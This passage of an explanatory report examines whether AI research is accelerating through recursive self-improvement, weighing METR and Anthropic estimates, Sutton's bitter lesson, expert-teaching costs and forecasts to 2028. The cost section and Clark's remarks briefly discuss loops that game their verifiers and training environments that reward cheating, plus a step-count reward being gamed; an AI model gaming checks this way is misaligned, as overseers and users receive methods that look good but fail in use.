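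*NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*, from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports stronger results on a related contest that counts training steps instead of time. It covers 153 runs across 18 models. The starting code needed 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600, which no model matched. Claude Fable 5 got down to 2,726, closing 81.7% of the gap, while the older Opus 4.8 closed 39.4%. Fable 5 had closed only about 41% after its first 24 hours and kept improving over 8.7 days. These figures come from each model's best run, and published human solutions may have been in the training data, a problem METR raised about the original contest.

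### A one-off speed-up or bootstrapping?

A company may double its pace of progress by gaining a useful tool once, then continue at that pace without speeding up further. Bootstrapping requires each gain to raise the rate of the next one. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those further increases must also not shrink towards zero.

Suppose a company's models used to gain 10 points a year on some index, and AI help raises this to 20. In the table, the first increase in pace leads to no further increase, to a series of increases each half as large as the last, or to a series each 1.2 times as large:

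| Year | One-off speed-up | Each increase half the last | Each increase 1.2 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI help | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 25 | 32 |
| 3 | 20 | 27.5 | 46.4 |
| 4 | 20 | 28.75 | 63.7 |

In the middle column, better models speed up work on their successors, but the pace never exceeds 30 points a year. Only the last column shows self-sustaining acceleration.

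METR's main estimate fits all three columns equally well, because it compares a single pace before October 2025 with a single pace after, and all three columns go from 10 to 20 at that point. Another year of data might not be enough to tell them apart. METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 corresponds to 15 to 28 points a year in the table. With a similar margin of error in year 2, 20 would be impossible to tell from 25 and hard to tell from 32. The difference between 20 and 46 in year 3 would be clear.

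Anthropic also reports one change of pace in the length of software tasks AI can complete, which used to double every seven months and now doubles about every four, 1.75 times as fast. Staff estimates of their own productivity doubled within a few months in 2026, but the poll is weak evidence both that there is a speed-up and that it is growing.

A more direct test would compare successive models on the same task and budget, as *RSIFlow* did with successive versions of its improver. Anthropic's code-speed test comes close, but measures only one narrow skill. Anthropic would also have to show that a better score led to faster progress on its next model.

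METR researchers and seven other economists modelled this problem in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. In a July note on the paper, METR (2026) explains that some people use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from better models to further improvement, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause ever faster growth, so the economists ask how strong the feedback is. They know least about how much a more capable model speeds up progress in algorithms. They list reasons why an acceleration might fade, such as shortages of data or of computing for experiments, but find none conclusive, and they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

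More data would help, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that laboratories publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute. If AI's share of the work rose steadily while the pace of progress stayed the same, the possibility in the one-off column would look more likely.

### Better algorithms and the need for compute

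How much AI can speed up its own development also depends on where progress comes from. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argues in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the growth in model capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations each, and public estimates of the computation used have usually been too high.

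Kaplan compares models' AECI scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on the index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below o1. Much of the gain therefore came after pretraining. But reinforcement learning also uses compute, so the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of algorithms.

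Kaplan's claim makes METR's estimate more plausible. If better algorithms supply 80% of the yearly rise in scores and growth in compute supplies the rest, then AI that doubles the rate of algorithmic progress makes overall progress 1.8 times as fast. If algorithms supplied only 40%, the same doubling would make it 1.4 times as fast. But algorithms also improved before AI gave much help, so their importance doesn't show that AI is now producing the improvements.

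Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Finding a better algorithm usually takes experiments, and an agent that proposes ten times as many ideas can't test them all on the same computers, so its choice of experiments matters more.

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by the research organisation Forethought, discusses this limit and a related one, that training each new generation of models can take months. Suppose a new model needs four months of research and two of training. If AI makes the research four times as fast, the cycle falls from six months to three, but faster research alone cannot bring it below two. Forethought argues that better algorithms could get around both limits by making experiments and training more efficient. If they also halved the training time in this example, the cycle would fall to two months.

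## Will human teaching or automated loops decide which technique gets used?

Automated loops will probably choose techniques for work that a program can check quickly and cheaply, while people will keep teaching techniques where checking is slow, expensive or a matter of judgment. On many tasks, people will set the goal and build the verifier, and a loop will search for methods. Proponents of each approach disagree mostly about how much work programs will ever be able to check this way, and about whether models will soon learn on the job as people do.

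### The bitter lesson

The best-known argument for automation is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use a lot of computation have beaten methods built on human knowledge. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode an understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition contest, statistical models beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract. In computer vision, networks that learn from data replaced features that researchers had designed by hand.

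Sutton's explanation is that computing keeps getting cheaper. Human knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off and a method that can use more computing overtakes it. He concludes that researchers should build in only methods for discovering things, and leave out the discoveries. For example, a proof agent might follow the rule that it should look for a counterexample before trying to prove a doubtful lemma. That rule is a discovery, and reinforcement learning is a way for a model to discover it. The gains from human-written skills on SkillsBench don't refute Sutton, because he expects human knowledge to help in the short term.

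However, all four examples had a clear score. The rules of a game determine who won, and people had transcribed the speech and labelled the images. *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, an essay from the machine-learning conference ICLR, points out that a program can generate as much chess data as it needs by playing, but people have to write the text that language models learn from. Scaling has therefore made these models more dependent on human knowledge. The essay quotes Sutton's doubt about whether language models are a case of the bitter lesson, since they use massive computation but also absorb a great deal of human knowledge. It also compares today's careful selection of training data, in which developers collect hundreds of examples of each pattern, with the old practice of writing hundreds of patterns by hand as rules.

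### Learning from experience

If human data is a crutch, the obvious next step is to let systems learn from the results of their own actions. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) say that laboratories have used up, or soon will, most of the human data that could still improve a strong model. They also think human judges limit what a model can learn, because an expert who scores a plan by reading it will give a low score to a good plan whose merits they don't recognize. They want rewards based on consequences, such as feedback from people who ate a cake rather than an expert's opinion of the recipe.

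Their main example is AlphaProof, which began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by mathematicians. It then generated 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs, and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues in reply to Sutton that imitating people and learning from experience complement each other.

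A proof checker is also close to an ideal verifier, and agents acting in the world have nothing like it. Current models can't keep learning as they work, either. In a lecture reported by The Tech (2026), Sutton said that conventional networks can fail catastrophically if they continue learning, because they forget old knowledge or lose the ability to learn more. He thinks solutions are taking shape but said "we don't have it yet", and gave this as the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples of the design he proposes.

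Sutton's position also supports today's self-improvement loops less than people often assume. Many of these loops use synthetic tasks for practice. Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* reports that he and Khurram Javed, his co-founder at Oak Lab, call synthetic data "a big mistake" because the world is far more complex than any simulator.

### Can many cheap trials replace judgment?

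A more practical argument for automation is that a system that can test enough ideas doesn't need good judgment about them, as Anthropic suggested about its research agents. In *Automating AI Research*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026) says that AI can already automate a major part of AI development. He sees most of this work as unglamorous engineering, such as debugging and adjusting settings, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans*. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that each leading lab's effective workforce will grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents.

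How far a loop can make up for weaker judgment by running more tests depends on how much computing time each test takes. Suppose one in five of a researcher's ideas works and the researcher tests one a day, while one in 100 of a loop's ideas works and the loop tests 200 a day. The loop finds two good ideas a day, and the researcher finds one every five days. But if each test takes up one of a computing cluster's ten places for a week, the cluster can run only ten tests a week. With all ten, the researcher would find two good ideas a week, and the loop would find one every ten weeks.

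The loop also needs a more accurate verifier than the researcher does. If the verifier wrongly approves 1% of bad ideas, the loop accepts two good ideas and about two bad ones from its 200 daily tests, so about half of its accepted ideas are bad. For the researcher, who tests fewer bad ideas for each good one, only about 4% of accepted ideas are bad. If the verifier approves 10% of bad ideas, only about one in eleven of the loop's accepted ideas is good.

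Patel made a more basic objection in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025). He compared the argument to the joke about a business that loses money on every sale but makes it up in volume. Automated researchers without a child's basic learning abilities, he argued, would have to find a learning algorithm that people have sought for most of a century. One reader replied that the agents wouldn't need any such insight if they could speed up ordinary research enough. A discovery 5 to 15 years away at the current pace might then take 1 to 3 years.

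### What experts still supply

AI labs continue to pay heavily for human teaching. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes recruiters who offer lawyers that rate to teach and grade models. Mercor, which finds experts for AI developers, had revenue of $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% from a year earlier, according to a July 2026 report by the Chinese outlet Zhidx. About 91% of that revenue came from companies that build foundation models. Mercor pays its experts roughly two-thirds of its revenue, which would be about $410 million for those six months. According to Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, Mercor's chief executive says labs want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply.

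Laboratories probably wouldn't spend this much if an automated loop could find the same knowledge in data they already have. The spending is also consistent with SkillsBench, where human-written skills helped most in fields such as healthcare, whose procedures rarely appear in training data.

But the money shows only what current models lack, and experts may be supplying things that models will need only once. The mathematician Bogdan Grechuk, who trains models for Mercor's competitor Surge AI, said he wrote problems that he was convinced no model would solve for two years, and ChatGPT solved them in half an hour. Much of the experts' work is also closer to building a verifier than to teaching a method. *Dagens PS* describes them writing clinical cases, legal questions and mathematics problems hard enough to make a model fail, then correcting its answer.

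### Teaching skills one at a time

Patel thinks the spending reveals a weakness in the models themselves. In the December 2025 essay, he described a supply chain of companies that build training environments to teach models skills such as using a web browser or writing financial models in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that human-level AI isn't close if they won't. People don't rehearse every program they might need before starting work. Patel quotes the researcher Beren Millidge, who compares the approach to old expert systems, whose builders paid experts to turn their thinking into code. Now experts write examples of their reasoning, and models learn to imitate those examples.

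Patel gives the example of a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher told her it would be easy to train a model to do this. Patel argues that each laboratory prepares its slides differently, and that it isn't worth building a separate training pipeline for each laboratory's slides and each small task. A human assistant learns each task from a few corrections.

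One good reply is that teaching a skill once and copying it to every user is more efficient than having each copy learn it separately. Patel accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but thinks most jobs depend on knowledge specific to one company. Another good reply is that training on enough varied tasks may produce a general ability to work out an unfamiliar job within a session. Patel treats this as an open question in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. Even if it works, what a model learns in a session is lost afterwards unless the developer puts it back into the weights. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted that this problem of continual learning would have a satisfying solution in 2026.

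Patel also argues that a task must be "grindable" as well as having a checkable result. By this he means that thousands of copies of an agent can attempt it from the same starting point. This is easy in programming, because every copy can have identical files. It is harder in online shopping. A program could easily check whether an agent ordered the right item, but the shop would block a thousand bots trying the same purchase. Developers can build imitation shops, but this takes a lot of labour. Nobody can replay an election or a court case a thousand times, and the results may take months or years to arrive.

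Slow results are especially a problem for reinforcement learning because it extracts little information from each attempt, as Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* emphasises. A pass or fail carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. A model that spent two years on a lawsuit would learn whether it won, but not which of its hundreds of decisions mattered.

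### When is a loop cheaper than an expert?

The macrophage example is partly about cost, which invented prices can illustrate. Suppose an expert charges $2,000 to teach one class of task, which is five hours at the lawyers' rate of $400 an hour. A loop needs a verifier that costs $10,000 to build, and then $100 of computing for each class.

| Classes of task | Expert | Loop with one shared verifier | Loop with a new verifier for each class |
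|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $2,000 | $10,100 | $10,100 |
| 5 | $10,000 | $10,500 | $50,500 |
| 6 | $12,000 | $10,600 | $60,600 |
| 20 | $40,000 | $12,000 | $202,000 |

If the classes share a verifier, the loop saves $1,900 per class compared with the expert, and its total cost is lower from the sixth class on. If each class needs its own verifier, as when every laboratory's slides need a separate one, the loop costs about five times as much as the expert, however many classes there are.

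The result also changes if the loop can game its verifier. Suppose that in 30% of classes the loop finds a method that scores well but fails in use. If someone spends $200 per class checking for these failures and pays an expert $2,000 to replace each bad method, the loop costs an average of $900 per class and becomes cheaper than human teaching only from the tenth class. If nobody checks and each bad method causes $10,000 of damage, the loop costs an average of $3,100 per class and never pays for itself.

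Clark warns that training environments often make cheating the most efficient solution, which teaches a model that cheating is good. He also worries that errors will build up when AI systems train their successors. An alignment method that is 99.9% accurate would be about 95% accurate after 50 generations and 60% after 500.

The $100 for each class assumes that trials are cheap, for example 100 trials at $1 each. An expert could also spend half an hour, at $200, narrowing the search to ten trials. The next table leaves out the verifier and shows the cost of finding a method for one class:

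| Price of one trial | Loop alone | Loop with half an hour of expert advice | Expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | $210 | $2,000 |
| $10 | $1,000 | $300 | $2,000 |
| $100 | $10,000 | $1,200 | $2,000 |
| $1,000 | $100,000 | $10,200 | $2,000 |

When a trial costs $1, human advice isn't worth paying for. Combining advice with an automated loop is cheapest at intermediate prices, but at $1,000 a trial the loop isn't worth running. Anthropic's research agents, whose trials were cheap, gained nothing overall from starting with human ideas.

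The number of trials a loop needs depends on how far the task is from the training data, because the loop can only keep a method that the model proposes. If the model proposes the right method in 1% of trials, 100 trials have a 63% chance of including it. If the model proposes it in only one of every 10,000 trials, that chance is about 1%, and an expert who can name the method is very valuable.

An automated loop is well suited to making training code run faster, because a timer can score any version, a failed trial wastes only a few minutes, and models have read a huge amount of code. A person is better suited to advising a company on whether a court will enforce an unusual contract clause, because few cases are alike, the verdict may be years away, and a mistake harms a client.

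### Dividing the work

Silver and Sutton describe a way to combine human direction with automated learning. A user might tell an agent "improve my fitness", and the system would build a reward from heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust it based on how satisfied the user was. A small amount of human data could then steer a large amount of independent learning. But a reward based on step counts is easy to game, so the user would have to notice when the numbers improve but their fitness doesn't.

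Researchers at Facebook have proposed something similar for AI research, with people and AI systems improving each other's work from the first idea to the experiment. Clark calls this a sensible goal that may be hard to achieve. One difficulty is that people's share of the work could shrink, since models can also learn to write verifiers. In *CoEvoSkills*, a second session of the model wrote most of the tests, although people still wrote the test that decided whether a skill was good enough.

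Richard Socher, whose start-up Recursive aims to build self-improving AI, thinks people often confuse self-improvement with automated research. According to Xataka, he said at the Web Summit in Lisbon that using AI to write code or train a smaller AI is only a very weak form of self-improvement. In the full version, a system would have access to everything that shaped it, from its training data to its reinforcement learning, and use it to build a new version of itself. By this standard, most of the published experiments are automated research. In Socher's full version, people would still set the rewards and goals, and he thinks the priority is to check ideas as quickly as possible. Recursive's first model, Flint, took three and a half months and a lot of human work.

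Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* describes a paper by researchers in China that treats the difference between human teaching and automated loops as one of degree. The paper defines five levels, and people lead most of the development at the lower ones.

### Doubts about self-improvement

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, accepts that models have become much better at tasks a program can check, including code, but denies that this gives them the other abilities they would need to improve themselves indefinitely. He compares a closed loop to a microphone picking up sound from its own speaker. Copies of one model share the same training, so they converge on the same tasks and ideas. But giving Anthropic's nine research agents different starting points was enough to stop them from converging, so convergence may be easy to prevent.

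Salvaggio's better evidence is a study that gave agents research questions from unpublished NeurIPS 2026 submissions and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. The agents could do the engineering, but they were poor at choosing hypotheses and deciding what evidence would settle a question, and they didn't start over when an approach had plainly failed. Agents with a numerical score have switched approaches much more sensibly, which suggests that they depend on the score to judge when to switch.

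In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On the simplest reading, each gain now leads to another only a tenth to a fifth as large, so an initial gain of 10 points would eventually grow to between 11 and 12.5. Naam wrote before METR estimated in November that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled, and he says better data could change his conclusion.

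### What each side expects by the end of 2028

Clark gives a 60% chance that an AI system will train a more powerful successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028, and a 30% chance that this will happen by 2027. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI to be able to take over AI research in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance for 2027 a little under 50%. If these forecasts are right, learned methods will probably soon beat expert-written ones on unfamiliar tasks, and laboratories will probably stop buying worked examples.

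Patel has moved towards this view. Buntz, in *As AI bubble talk grows*, quotes him in November 2026 as saying that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away. He also expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030, according to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI’s Next Leap*. The first forecast is compatible with his doubts about fields where testing is slower, because AI research has fast tests, but the second is harder to reconcile with them.

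Those who expect human teaching to last would predict that laboratories will keep spending on experts and that models will remain weak where feedback is slow. Mercor expects that by 2028 it will earn more from start-ups and large companies than from AI laboratories, as experts increasingly help to test and train models for particular businesses. Mercor has an interest in that forecast, but it fits Patel's point that much useful knowledge is specific to individual companies.

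A mixed outcome might look like Patel's picture of late 2027. An AI works alongside someone for a week and gets a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and the developer trains the shared model on what the AI learned in the successful sessions. People would no longer teach the method but would still judge the results, and they would judge them badly if they approved work that only looked good. Salvaggio's argument implies that the largest gains would still be in tasks with automatic checks. Naam expects very fast progress without a runaway.

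What laboratories buy will distinguish these outcomes better than their total spending on experts, which could rise whether experts are teaching methods or building tests. If laboratories shift from buying worked solutions to buying verifiers and training environments, loops are taking over the choice of method. If they later stop buying those too, models have probably learned to judge their own work.
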